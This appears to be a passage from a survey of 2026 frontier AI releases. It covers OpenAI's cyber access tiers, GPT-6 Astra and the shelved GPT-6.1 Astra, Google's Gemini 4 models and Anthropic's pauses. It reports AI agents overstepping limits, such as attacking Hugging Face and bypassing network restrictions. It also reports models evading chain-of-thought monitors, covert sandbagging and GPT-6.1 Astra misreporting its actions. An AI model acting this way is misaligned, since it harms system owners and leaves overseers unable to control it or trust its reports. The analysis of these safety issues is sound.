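OpenAI also built models in 2026 that could help attackers. It released each general-purpose model to the public with safeguards against hacking and gave verified defenders versions that refused fewer requests, whereas Anthropic had limited Mythos Preview to a short list of partners. OpenAI kept to its approach in September, when GPT-6 Astra became its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. Less than four weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of the model's behavior.

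### Trusted Access for Cyber

The programme began on 5 February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, the first coding model that OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate cyberattacks, so the rating was a precaution. Classifiers looked for suspicious activity and sent high-risk requests to the older GPT-5.2, according to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*. Anthropic later did much the same with Fable 5 and Opus 4.8.

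These safeguards also obstructed people whose job is to fix software. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a defender or an attacker. Under Trusted Access for Cyber, OpenAI verified users' identities and then lifted some of the blocks. Individuals sent a photo of a government ID, which the company Persona processed (Willison, 2026). Security teams that needed more access could ask to join an invitation-only group with more permissive models.

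On 14 April, a week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI said in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 fine-tuned to refuse fewer security requests. The model could analyse compiled programs without their source code, which helps defenders examine suspected malware but also helps attackers look for flaws in commercial software. OpenAI gave it first to vetted security firms, organisations and researchers, and warned that it might limit access where it could not see how people used the model, such as on another company's platform.

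GPT-5.5-Cyber followed on 7 May, in a limited preview for defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI had trained it mainly to be more permissive, and did not expect it to beat the ordinary GPT-5.5 on every cyber test. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares the levels of access using a published flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. When asked for a working exploit, the public GPT-5.5 declined and offered safer help, such as a program that checks for vulnerable versions. With trusted access, GPT-5.5 wrote the exploit and a practice server to test it on, but declined to run the exploit against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber built a tool for doing so and tested it on a practice server. To offset these looser limits, OpenAI verified users more strictly, restricted them to approved uses and monitored for misuse.

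Days later OpenAI launched Daybreak, which combined these levels of access with its code-repair tool and a group of security companies (The Next Web, *OpenAI launches Daybreak to take on Anthropic’s Mythos in cyber defence*, 2026). On 10 August it reorganised access into two tiers, Blue and Red, and added GPT-5.6-Cyber (*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026).

| Access | Who qualifies | How | What it unlocks |
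|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted Access for Cyber, February | Individuals and firms that do security work | Individuals prove their identity online; firms apply through an OpenAI representative | Fewer blocks on finding flaws, analysing malware and checking patches |
| GPT-5.4-Cyber, April | Vetted security firms, organisations and researchers | Members apply again and give more proof that they are defenders | Fewer refusals, and analysis of compiled programs |
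| GPT-5.5-Cyber, May | Defenders of critical infrastructure | Stronger verification and controls on the account | Attacks on systems whose owners have agreed to a test |
| Daybreak Blue, August | Approved individuals and organisations doing authorised defensive work | Identity check, legal attestations, monitoring | GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's main public model, without the classifiers that block cyber requests |
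| Daybreak Red, August | Teams whose authorised work includes exploit development, red-teaming or advanced research on flaws | The same checks, and a request for this tier | GPT-5.6-Cyber |

SecureWorld's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.4-Cyber, Expands Trusted Access Program* (2026) describes how firms applied in April. In May OpenAI said it still blocked trusted users from stealing passwords, deploying malware and attacking other people's systems.

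The Blue and Red tiers share checks but differ greatly in what their models will do. OpenAI measured how often each model completed advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits or getting past a login. The public GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them, the same model with Blue access 2.0%, GPT-5.5-Cyber 57.3%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber 95.0%. Blue access removes the classifiers around the model but not the refusals it learnt in training, so it is useful mainly to defenders whose everyday work sets off the classifiers. Someone who got into the Red tier dishonestly would meet few refusals, so OpenAI has to rely on vetting and monitoring there.

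One of OpenAI's sample requests was for a tool to get past the password store on a Mac and decrypt the cookies saved by Chrome. Only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied. Both professional testers and people stealing accounts might need such a tool.

GPT-5.6-Cyber was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at turning known flaws into exploits on the benchmark ExploitGym, but worse at reporting the flaws it found, and worse on ExploitBench within the usual limit of 300 turns. OpenAI used it to find two flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code, which together got past one of V8's inner defences. The model also found more than 400 flaws that could give an attacker extra privileges in the core of a popular operating system. OpenAI rated the model High rather than Critical. A Critical model must work without human help, and OpenAI's researchers had directed and checked at least some of this work, but drawing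 the line between the two ratings still takes a lot of judgement.

OpenAI also lets partners build its cyber models into their own products (*Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*, 2026). The partners include Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*. Far more organisations can benefit this way than OpenAI could vet itself. But with a partner between it and the final user, OpenAI loses visibility, which it had worried about in April.

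### Wider or narrower access

OpenAI's main argument for wide access, made in its April announcement, is that it is neither practical nor appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wanted objective criteria, such as identity checks, that it could apply automatically to both small and large organisations. It also argued that risk depends on who uses a model and how, as well as on the model itself. In February it had already said that many capable models would soon be widely available, some with open weights, so defenders needed to start early.

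In April, Anthropic argued for narrow access because its safeguards were not yet good enough for the public, and a few well-placed partners could protect everyone who used their software. But a small bank also needs help with its own private systems, and OpenAI's approach meets that need better.

The apparent disagreement between the two companies also came partly from a difference in their models' capabilities. OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient for GPT-5.4, while Anthropic was holding back a model that could build exploits much more reliably than its predecessors. OpenAI did accept that its more permissive models required more restricted deployment.

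There is still disagreement about how far to trust identity checks, which establish who a person is but not what they intend. Suppose, with invented figures, that one approved user in 1,000 is an attacker. A programme of 5,000 users would then admit about five. With Blue access, those five would gain little on the most dangerous requests, because the model still refuses nearly all of them, whereas with Red access they would have a model that refuses almost nothing. Wide access is therefore easier to defend for a tier like Blue than for one like Red. OpenAI recommended Blue to most defenders and asked for a specific reason to use Red.

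By autumn the companies' programmes had become more alike. Anthropic accepted applications to its Cyber Verification Program, and OpenAI reserved Astra's most advanced cyber abilities for a small group at first. OpenAI also began to subsidise defenders who could not afford access. According to its page on *Daybreak*, local governments, community banks, non-profits, open-source maintainers and others can register for a share of $1 billion in credits over six months. In a related project with the security firm Trail of Bits, OpenAI reports 1,885 findings across 65 open-source projects, 661 patches and 458 patches that maintainers accepted. Defenders can clearly use the help, but this project had expert reviewers, so its results are weak evidence of what thousands of verified individuals have achieved.

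### Whether OpenAI was answering Anthropic

Several observers thought OpenAI's April launch was a reaction to Mythos Preview. Willison said GPT-5.4-Cyber appeared to be "OpenAI's answer to Claude Mythos", and SecureWorld also called it an answer. Constellation Research's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.4-Cyber, beefed-up Trusted Access for Cyber program* (2026) considered "Anthropic envy" as an explanation but also saw a safer pattern of release emerging. In May, Engadget's *Daybreak is OpenAI's response to Anthropic's Claude Mythos* said the same of Daybreak as Willison and SecureWorld had of GPT-5.4-Cyber.

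They were inferring this from the dates. OpenAI gave a different reason, saying it expected to release more capable models over the next few months. The programme had also begun two months before Anthropic's announcement, and already included an invitation-only group for permissive models. A week is a short time to fine-tune, test and launch a new version, so OpenAI had probably started before 7 April, although news of Mythos had leaked in March.

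The evidence suggests that OpenAI did not invent trusted access in response to Anthropic, but Anthropic's announcement may have affected the launch date or how prominently OpenAI presented the programme, which Willison admitted he had missed in February. No internal document or staff account has confirmed such an effect, unlike in the case of Google's chatbot Bard.

### From "cannot rule out" to release in 27 days

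OpenAI was already under pressure over its internal safeguards when it tested Astra. In July its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI learnt of the attack only a week later. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI responded by pausing some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, while it isolated its research systems more thoroughly.

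On the evening of 6 August, OpenAI concluded from tests and expert assessments that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capability. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and said it would have government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow development until the right safeguards were in place, as the Preparedness Framework required.

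By 18 August some of Astra's paused training and evaluation jobs had resumed, but a significant number were still waiting to move to more secure systems, with safety research first in the queue. OpenAI now monitored all uses of Astra that involved tools, which took roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored work itself. If the monitors flagged a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to stop the job unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI's largest planned training run, for a future version of Astra, stayed on hold until 28 August.

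On 1 September OpenAI designated Astra Critical. It described the model in terms of the first of the framework's two conditions, which covers finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI discounted the result because the model may have remembered some of the answers from training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in one task Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different one and used that instead. OpenAI therefore made a new test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

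OpenAI's experts then tested Astra on a hardened browser and operating system. Astra built a complete attack that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in the operating system to give an ordinary account full control. These results are more convincing than the benchmark because the flaws were new and the defences were in place. But they cover only a few kinds of software, so OpenAI had to extrapolate to "many" critical systems, and it chose the interpretation that required it to add safeguards.

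OpenAI first released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the initial warning, to a limited set of organisations in the Daybreak programme. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI expected to offer it to Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise subscribers and to API customers "in the coming days". OpenAI also planned to offer it through Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services. A few days is enough time to notice faults in the service, but hardly enough to learn whether determined attackers can get past the safeguards.

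### Why OpenAI released a Critical model

OpenAI's framework allows the release of a model rated Critical but calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI decided that Astra's safeguards reduced the risk enough for release, and blocked the most dangerous cyber work instead of withholding the whole model. Ordinary users could use Astra to review their code for security but not to write exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. OpenAI first gave a small group of testers access for advanced cyber work, and planned to extend that access through Daybreak Blue.

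This arrangement resembles Anthropic's release of Fable 5 more than its handling of Mythos Preview. The two companies' decisions also show that a formal rating does little to determine who can use a model. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public in April even though its policy had no cyber threshold, while OpenAI sold Astra to the public in September, with parts blocked, despite rating it at the highest level under its own policy.

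OpenAI used separate safeguards against misuse by attackers and unauthorised actions by the model.

| Safeguard | Danger | OpenAI's evidence | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model to refuse | Misuse | Refused 91.5% of jailbreak attempts in cyber tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol | Some attempts still worked |
| Classifiers that screen requests, now with more context from earlier conversations | Misuse | Testing by people and automated attackers | Harmless security work may be blocked |
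| Broader refusals for accounts that OpenAI considers risky | Misuse | None given as a score | OpenAI must first identify the account |
| Vetting for advanced cyber work | Misuse | None given as a score | An approved user may be dishonest |
| Training the model to respect limits | Unauthorised action | Attacked none of the decoy targets in a test; GPT-5.6 Sol did so 55.4% of the time | Two decoys in one kind of task |
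| Monitoring of all use with tools, which can stop a task | Unauthorised action | Based on OpenAI's internal system | Astra can hide some of its reasoning |

The refusal score measures one layer of protection on prompts designed to defeat it, so it does not measure the share of attackers who would succeed. OpenAI still needs the other layers, because if each new jailbreak had an independent 8.5% chance of working, someone who tried ten would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts would be related, however, and classifiers might stop the answer or lead OpenAI to close the account before the tenth attempt.

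OpenAI expected its safeguards to interrupt more legitimate work than it ultimately wanted, including long tasks unrelated to security. If the monitor flags possible unauthorised behaviour, a ChatGPT user may be able to review the action before continuing, but a task running through the API stops. Like Anthropic with Fable 5, OpenAI accepted more false alarms to release sooner.

### The dispute over monitoring

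The main criticism at the launch concerned Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts. OpenAI monitors this text for signs of planned misbehavior. Axios reported much discussion about whether OpenAI had trained Astra in ways that made it and later models harder to monitor.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists reduced monitorability among the most important facts about the release. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information. In one experiment, OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a decoy target. A monitor that read only the chain of thought caught every successful attack when Astra had not been told about the monitoring. It caught substantially fewer once a message mentioned the monitor, although nobody had asked Astra to hide anything. Some of the attacks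 then involved no written reasoning. A second monitor, which could also see Astra's actions, still caught them all.

Deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, was harder to catch. OpenAI told GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that they were doing so. The chain-of-thought monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch covert sandbagging by Astra.

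This weakness affects the capability thresholds as well as the monitoring. OpenAI rated Astra High but not Critical for biological and chemical weapons, and below High for automating AI research. These ratings assume that the model tried its best in the tests. OpenAI had seen Astra sandbag only when instructed to, so there is no particular reason to distrust the results. However, OpenAI cannot easily check them by reading the model's reasoning.

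AISI's own tests raised concerns about how well Astra could be monitored. Without writing out any reasoning, Astra could solve half of the competition maths problems that take a person about 31 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI warned that the Astra figure might be inflated if the problems had appeared in the training data. Astra also followed instructions about the form of its reasoning 93% of the time, up from 48%. In long simulated attacks, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries that OpenAI gives outside users were missing. AISI did not have time to test whether Astra could evade monitors during such tasks.

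OpenAI replied that Astra still seemed unable to hide the reasoning it needs for complex tasks. When told to secretly solve hard maths problems during programming work, it could not do so without the monitor detecting it. OpenAI still called the decline in monitorability serious. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed getting models to write out more of their reasoning, or also monitoring their internal activity. OpenAI deserves credit for doing this research before the launch and publishing it, but it released the model to the public before the remedies were in place.

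OpenAI also said in its defence that Astra behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol, so the monitors had less to catch. In a simulation of OpenAI's own coding work, Astra received about 53% fewer flags for more serious misbehaviour. In a test where the model met a barrier such as an "access denied" message, Astra looked for a way around it 19% of the time, compared with 64% for Sol. OpenAI counted this behaviour as a failure. On 9 September it added a warning to the system card that a lack of failures in its tests did not prove the model was reliable elsewhere.

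AISI's later results support that warning. In simulations, AISI found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software they install, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The results suggest that Astra's better behaviour in OpenAI's tests, some of which used decoys or blocked commands, did not carry over to every situation.

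### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October 2026, but said on 28 September that it had shelved the release. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told the press that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its scope and authorisation, or on how it reported its actions to users (CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). The statement included no score or cut-off.

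The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, reported that the model sometimes continued a task without asking permission and used outside tools when that could be unsafe. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) recounts that the model also showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor and did not always report its actions accurately.

Despite these faults, GPT-6.1 Astra was less "lazy" than earlier models, meaning less likely to give up when a task became difficult. Jain described a trade-off between this improvement and the faults. An agent that cannot open a file may need to try another method to be useful, but if the file is locked because the user has no right to it, getting around the lock would be unauthorized access. Training that rewards finishing the task can therefore make a model both more useful and more likely to overstep.

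OpenAI decided to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra three days after disclosing that an agent in training had bypassed its network restrictions on 20 September and contacted a public chatbot. OpenAI said the agent was a different model. The incident may have made the company more cautious about releasing a model that ignored limits, but the reasons it gave for the decision came from tests of GPT-6.1 Astra itself.

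Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because attackers might misuse its capabilities, so it could reduce the danger by choosing trustworthy users. Choosing users does much less when the danger comes from the model's own behaviour, such as exceeding its instructions. An honest hospital administrator could ask such a model to tidy up a database and find that it had changed records it had no permission to touch. Verified defenders might be in more danger than the public, because they use these models on sensitive systems and with fewer blocks.

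A rival's launch also matters less when the decision is whether to release an unreliable agent. Releasing a hacking model can add less risk if a rival has already released one, but a rival's unreliable agent does not make OpenAI's safer for the customers who would run it. A company could still release such an agent early to compete, but it would have a weaker safety argument for doing so.

OpenAI also had some commercial reason to be cautious, since few businesses want an agent that misreports its work. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra therefore probably lost it fewer sales than holding back a model that customers were happy with would have. OpenAI had learnt the risk of releasing a flawed model in 2025, when it had to withdraw a GPT-4o update that agreed too readily with users, but this time it found the fault before launch.

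Withholding a model from the public prevents outsiders from misusing it unless they steal it, but does not protect the developer from a model that oversteps when staff test or use it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during an internal evaluation, and OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have stopped them. For this kind of danger, controls on internal deployment matter at least as much as the decision about release.

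A behavioural fault may also be easier to repair than a dangerous ability, because a developer can try to train the fault away without making the model less useful. OpenAI plans to find out what caused the decline and keep refining the underlying model, which could lead to later versions of GPT-6, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. It will then have to use tests to judge whether the model has learnt to stay within its limits or only to hide what it does, and Astra's results suggest that telling the two apart is becoming harder.

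## Google and Anthropic hold models back while rivals launch, September to November 2026

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, its new flagship model, on 30 September 2026, two days after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. At first only selected cybersecurity partners could use Argon, but about two weeks later Google was selling it to developers and subscribers. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the industry to slow down, but the company kept launching models until 9 November. By the end of November, it had paused the general release of new frontier models, limited its own staff's use of one model and postponed training another.

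### Gemini 4 Argon

Google already had a programme for giving defenders early access, the Fairwind Program. Flynn (2026), its vice president of security and privacy, announced it on 2 September in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*. The programme is for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and companies whose software many others depend on. It had more than 650 partners, over three times as many as Anthropic's Project Glasswing had in June. Partners may give access only to their own security, incident-response and penetration-testing teams, and must protect it with measures such as multi-factor authentication. They may not resell or share it, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*.

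The first model Google offered through Fairwind was Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, a cheaper model specialised in finding and repairing flaws. Argon is a general-purpose model for software, legal and financial work as well as security, so restricting it affected many more potential customers.

Google said it would test Argon with Fairwind partners before offering it more widely because safe release was its top priority as models became more capable, according to InfoCom's *Η Google παρουσιάζει το νέο μοντέλο αιχμής, το Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Google DeepMind adds on its *Fairwind Program* page that a model that helps people find and fix serious flaws could be an equally powerful threat in the wrong hands. Both explanations are general, and neither ties the decision to a capability threshold. Google also announced that Argon scored 68% on CWE-bench, but that benchmark measures how well a model repairs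 flaws, so the score is weak evidence of how much Argon would help an attacker.

Thousands of Google employees were already using Argon when the company announced it. They used it, for example, to convert C and C++ code to Rust, a language that prevents many common memory errors.

Google had said that paying customers would get Argon next, but had not set a date. In mid-October it opened the model to developers through its API and to Google AI Pro and Ultra subscribers, as Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app* reported. Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users* noted that free users still had no access. The cheaper subscription costs $20 a month in the United States, which would not deter a criminal, so Argon was generally available from then on and protection against misuse depended on its safeguards.

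Google used the two weeks to test those safeguards further, according to Finance.ua's *Google відкрила глобальний доступ до ШІ-моделі Gemini 4 Argon*. It also kept a separate version with looser cyber restrictions for vetted specialists in Fairwind. This is much like Anthropic's arrangement with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, except that Google gave defenders the model two weeks before everyone else.

Two weeks is enough to find some weaknesses in a model's safeguards, as AISI's quick results against Fable 5 had shown. It is a short head start for defenders, because patches take time to write and install. But Fairwind's partners kept an advantage after October because they could use the less restricted version, which the public could not.

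### Gemini 4 Carbon and the pace of Google's launches

Google repeated the process with Gemini 4 Carbon, a model for long and difficult engineering tasks. It gave Carbon to a small group of security specialists on 28 October and began selling it on 10 November, according to Mynavi News' *Google最上位AI「Gemini 4 Carbon」を一般提供。複数エージェントによる開発作業にも対応* (2026). Free Press Journal's *Google Unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, Claims Strong Cybersecurity Benchmarks* reported that Google was still testing the safeguards when it announced the model and had not said when it would widen access.

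By Google's own figures, Carbon was better than its rivals at both attack and defence. Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier* lists Carbon's score on the exploit-building benchmark ExploitGym as 54.8%, compared with 42.4% for GPT-6 Astra. On CWE-bench, Carbon led Argon and Astra by only three points. Nobody had published independent tests at the time of the announcement.

These scores gave Google more reason to be careful with Carbon than with Argon, yet it restricted Carbon for 13 days and Argon for about 14. This may be because Carbon used the same layers of safeguards as Argon, including refusal training, real-time defences against misuse and monitoring of the model's written reasoning. Reusing safeguards saves time, but what is adequate for one model may not be for a stronger one, because each failure gives an attacker more capable help.

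Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, said Carbon "illustrates the pace at which we're pushing the frontier forward", and that Google was strengthening its safeguards at the same time. Willison lists Hydrogen in the same series as Argon and Carbon, and Google later added Neon.

Google's models had close competitors. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, Carbon scored 59, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and Astra scored 57. Google's introductory price for Argon and Carbon was $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a fifth of what Anthropic had charged for Fable 5 in June. A long restriction would probably have lost Google sales, because customers who couldn't get its models could easily have bought similar ones.

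That gives Google a motive for keeping the restrictions short, but no internal document or staff account shows that it cut its tests because of a rival. Investors may also have influenced the timing, since Google announced Carbon on the day its parent company, Alphabet, reported quarterly results.

### Amodei's call for a slower pace

Anthropic had paused some training in the summer, after Claude models took unauthorised actions during security tests. It moved some teams to other work and required each to meet security criteria before returning, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The following week, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that all the leading companies should improve their models more slowly.

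He gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). The July attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents had gone after targets nobody had asked them to attack, also alarmed him. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could hijack computers across the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

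Misuse by people was also a worry. Just before the essay, Anthropic had published a 154-page report on people who had misused Claude between December 2025 and August 2026. Indian Express' *Why Anthropic CEO wants AI companies to slow model development* (2026) describes cases in which attackers had the model run operations against several victims at once, for hours or days, with little supervision. One operation linked to China hit about 50 organisations. In several of the most serious break-ins, though, a person had directed every step, and Anthropic concluded that autonomy had made attacks cheaper without making the worst ones more damaging. The report is Anthropic's own account of selected cases, so it shows that some attackers got useful work out of Claude before the company stopped them, but not how common such misuse is.

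Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to show the behaviour researchers needed to study. Models in 2026 could deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could learn from them. He believed an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if researchers spent it improving alignment (making models act in line with human values and intentions).

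His plan had three steps. First, each company would give independent evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to check its safety practices and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law made this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

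Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators. The slowing depended on agreements that did not yet exist, so the essay did not oblige the company to delay anything. On 22 September, less than two weeks after asking for a slower race, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5. Amodei had written that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress, so the launch was consistent with his position.

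### Three separate holds

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, the day before Google began selling Carbon. On 19 November Anthropic listed its shares and raised $81 billion, the largest initial public offering on record, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Its valuation reached $2 trillion on the first day and later settled at around $1.3 trillion, Scripps News reported.

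On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, in which he disclosed three different restrictions.

| | Pause in general release | Limited internal deployment | Pretraining delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic held back | The launch of new frontier models to the public | Full use by its own staff | The first stage of training its next model |
| Which model | More than one, not named | One frontier model, not named | A future model, not named |
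| What it wanted to improve | Misuse classifiers | Testing, monitoring and controls | Security of the weights, and alignment |
| How long | Until the classifiers are good enough | No length given | From November to January, at least six weeks |

The pause in general release is the closest to what Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in April. The company found that its misuse classifiers did not yet meet the standard it thought more capable models required. It chose to wait in November, although in June it had dealt with a similar problem by letting Fable 5's classifiers block many harmless requests, which allowed it to launch sooner.

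Limiting internal deployment addresses a different danger, that a model will exceed its instructions while staff use it. Amodei described this restriction in the past tense, as a delay to full use, so it may have ended by 30 November.

The pretraining delay concerns a model that does not yet exist. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns general abilities from a very large amount of data. Amodei said no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay. This distinguishes it from the summer's pauses at Anthropic and OpenAI.

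Some reports merged the pretraining delay with the limits on release and employee use. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, wrote that Anthropic had delayed its latest model's public release and limited its use by employees, giving researchers six more weeks to strengthen its safeguards. But the passages Johnson quotes from Amodei give no length for either restriction. The six weeks apply to pretraining a model that Anthropic has not begun to train. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* kept the release pause separate. Readers of the merged version might expect a finished but dangerous model to go on sale in January, but the release pause could end sooner or last much longer.

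Anthropic has not said which finished models it is holding back. It released Fable 5.2 three weeks before the essay, so the pause either began after that release or does not cover updates of that size. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts that in August the company described a model "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5". Anthropic intended that model only for internal use, so it cannot be one of the delayed launches, and nothing connects it to the limits on staff use. A developer may keep a model for internal use, so its absence from the market does not show that the developer considers it dangerous.

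### How Anthropic planned to use the time

A model's weights exist as soon as training begins, so a thief already inside a company's systems can steal them long before the company decides on a release. Anthropic therefore wanted stronger security before it started training. It set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and planned to move more of its research into similar environments, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It also began replacing outside suppliers' software with its own, using Claude to speed up the work.

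The company said it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Outsiders cannot tell how much safer the repairs made the weights without knowing how serious the issues were. Amodei said the number was typical of what AI was now uncovering across the industry, which suggests other developers have similar backlogs.

Anthropic also moved technical employees from its capability teams to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Dozens had already moved, and more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders, were following. The company was improving the data and training tasks that shape a model's behaviour. Before using a significant new training method, it now assesses whether the method would make models less safe or harder to monitor. OpenAI had reported the monitoring problem with Astra.

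Anthropic also stages its own researchers' access to new models according to the purpose of their work. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research that makes future models more capable. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the delay as experimental. Safety researchers can use the model as soon as Anthropic approves it for internal use.

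Amodei proposed that legislation require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days when a model is much more capable than its predecessors. Anthropic's own waiting period is a sixth to a quarter as long. A longer wait would hinder the company more, because its researchers rely heavily on its newest models.

### Whether outsiders can check the delay

Outsiders cannot easily confirm that a company has not started something. They would need Anthropic's earlier schedule to show that it had planned to begin in November, and its computing records to show that it did not. Without these, a company could present a late delivery of chips as a safety measure. There is no evidence that Anthropic did this, but its announcement alone cannot rule it out.

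The evaluators Anthropic promised in September are its best means of having a delay verified. METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture now work inside the company. METR has already reviewed internal data and interviewed staff to estimate how fast Anthropic's models are improving, and checking a delay would require similar access.

Mowshowitz welcomed the commitment, which OpenAI also adopted, but objected that the companies were not giving evaluators the full access of an employee. He wrote that such access is expensive and annoying for even well-meaning companies to provide, because they have intellectual property to protect. Even with limited access, an evaluator could use the schedule and computing records to confirm the dates of the delay without seeing trade secrets. But judging whether the work done during that time will make the next model better aligned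 requires knowledge of how Anthropic trains it.

The same difficulty will arise in January. Anthropic says it will extend the delay if it is dissatisfied with its progress on safety and security, which leaves the judgement to the company. Amodei also promises that Anthropic would stop altogether if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz says Amodei does not explain why he believes safe development is possible, or how he would find out if he were wrong.

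### Whether six weeks is enough

The six-week delay was much shorter than the extra year or two Amodei had hoped for in September. He now argued that it was "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the delay would use up half of it.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that help from AI was much of the reason. At that rate, the six-week delay holds back as much progress as a 12-week delay would have in 2025. But the dangers also grow faster, so safety researchers have more to do in each week they gain.

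The next model's delay may be shorter or longer than six weeks. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues, and a better training method discovered in December could shorten the main run or produce a stronger model. But moving more than 100 people to safety work could slow the capability teams well beyond January. The outcome depends largely on how long those people stay in their new jobs.

The delay did not obviously hurt Anthropic with investors, as its shares rose 15.9% on the day the essay came out. One day's trading is weak evidence, since the price may have risen for unrelated reasons, and shareholders may have expected to lose little from a six-week delay. A pause long enough for the company to lose many customers would be a stronger test of how investors react.

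### Whether slowing down favours the leaders

Amodei acknowledged in September that critics accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, or seeking rules that protect it from competition. His own argument gives the suspicion some basis. He wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If every company slowed by the same amount, the leading companies would keep their lead. Mandatory audits and resident evaluators would also be easier for a company worth more than $1 trillion to afford than for a start-up.

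Other parts of Amodei's proposal do not fit that suspicion well. A company looking for protection would probably want a federal law that overrides stricter state laws and shields it from lawsuits. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he does not want compliance with AI legislation to protect companies from liability. Mowshowitz strongly agreed on both points. Anthropic's pretraining delay also gives its rivals at least six weeks to catch up, unless they slow down too.

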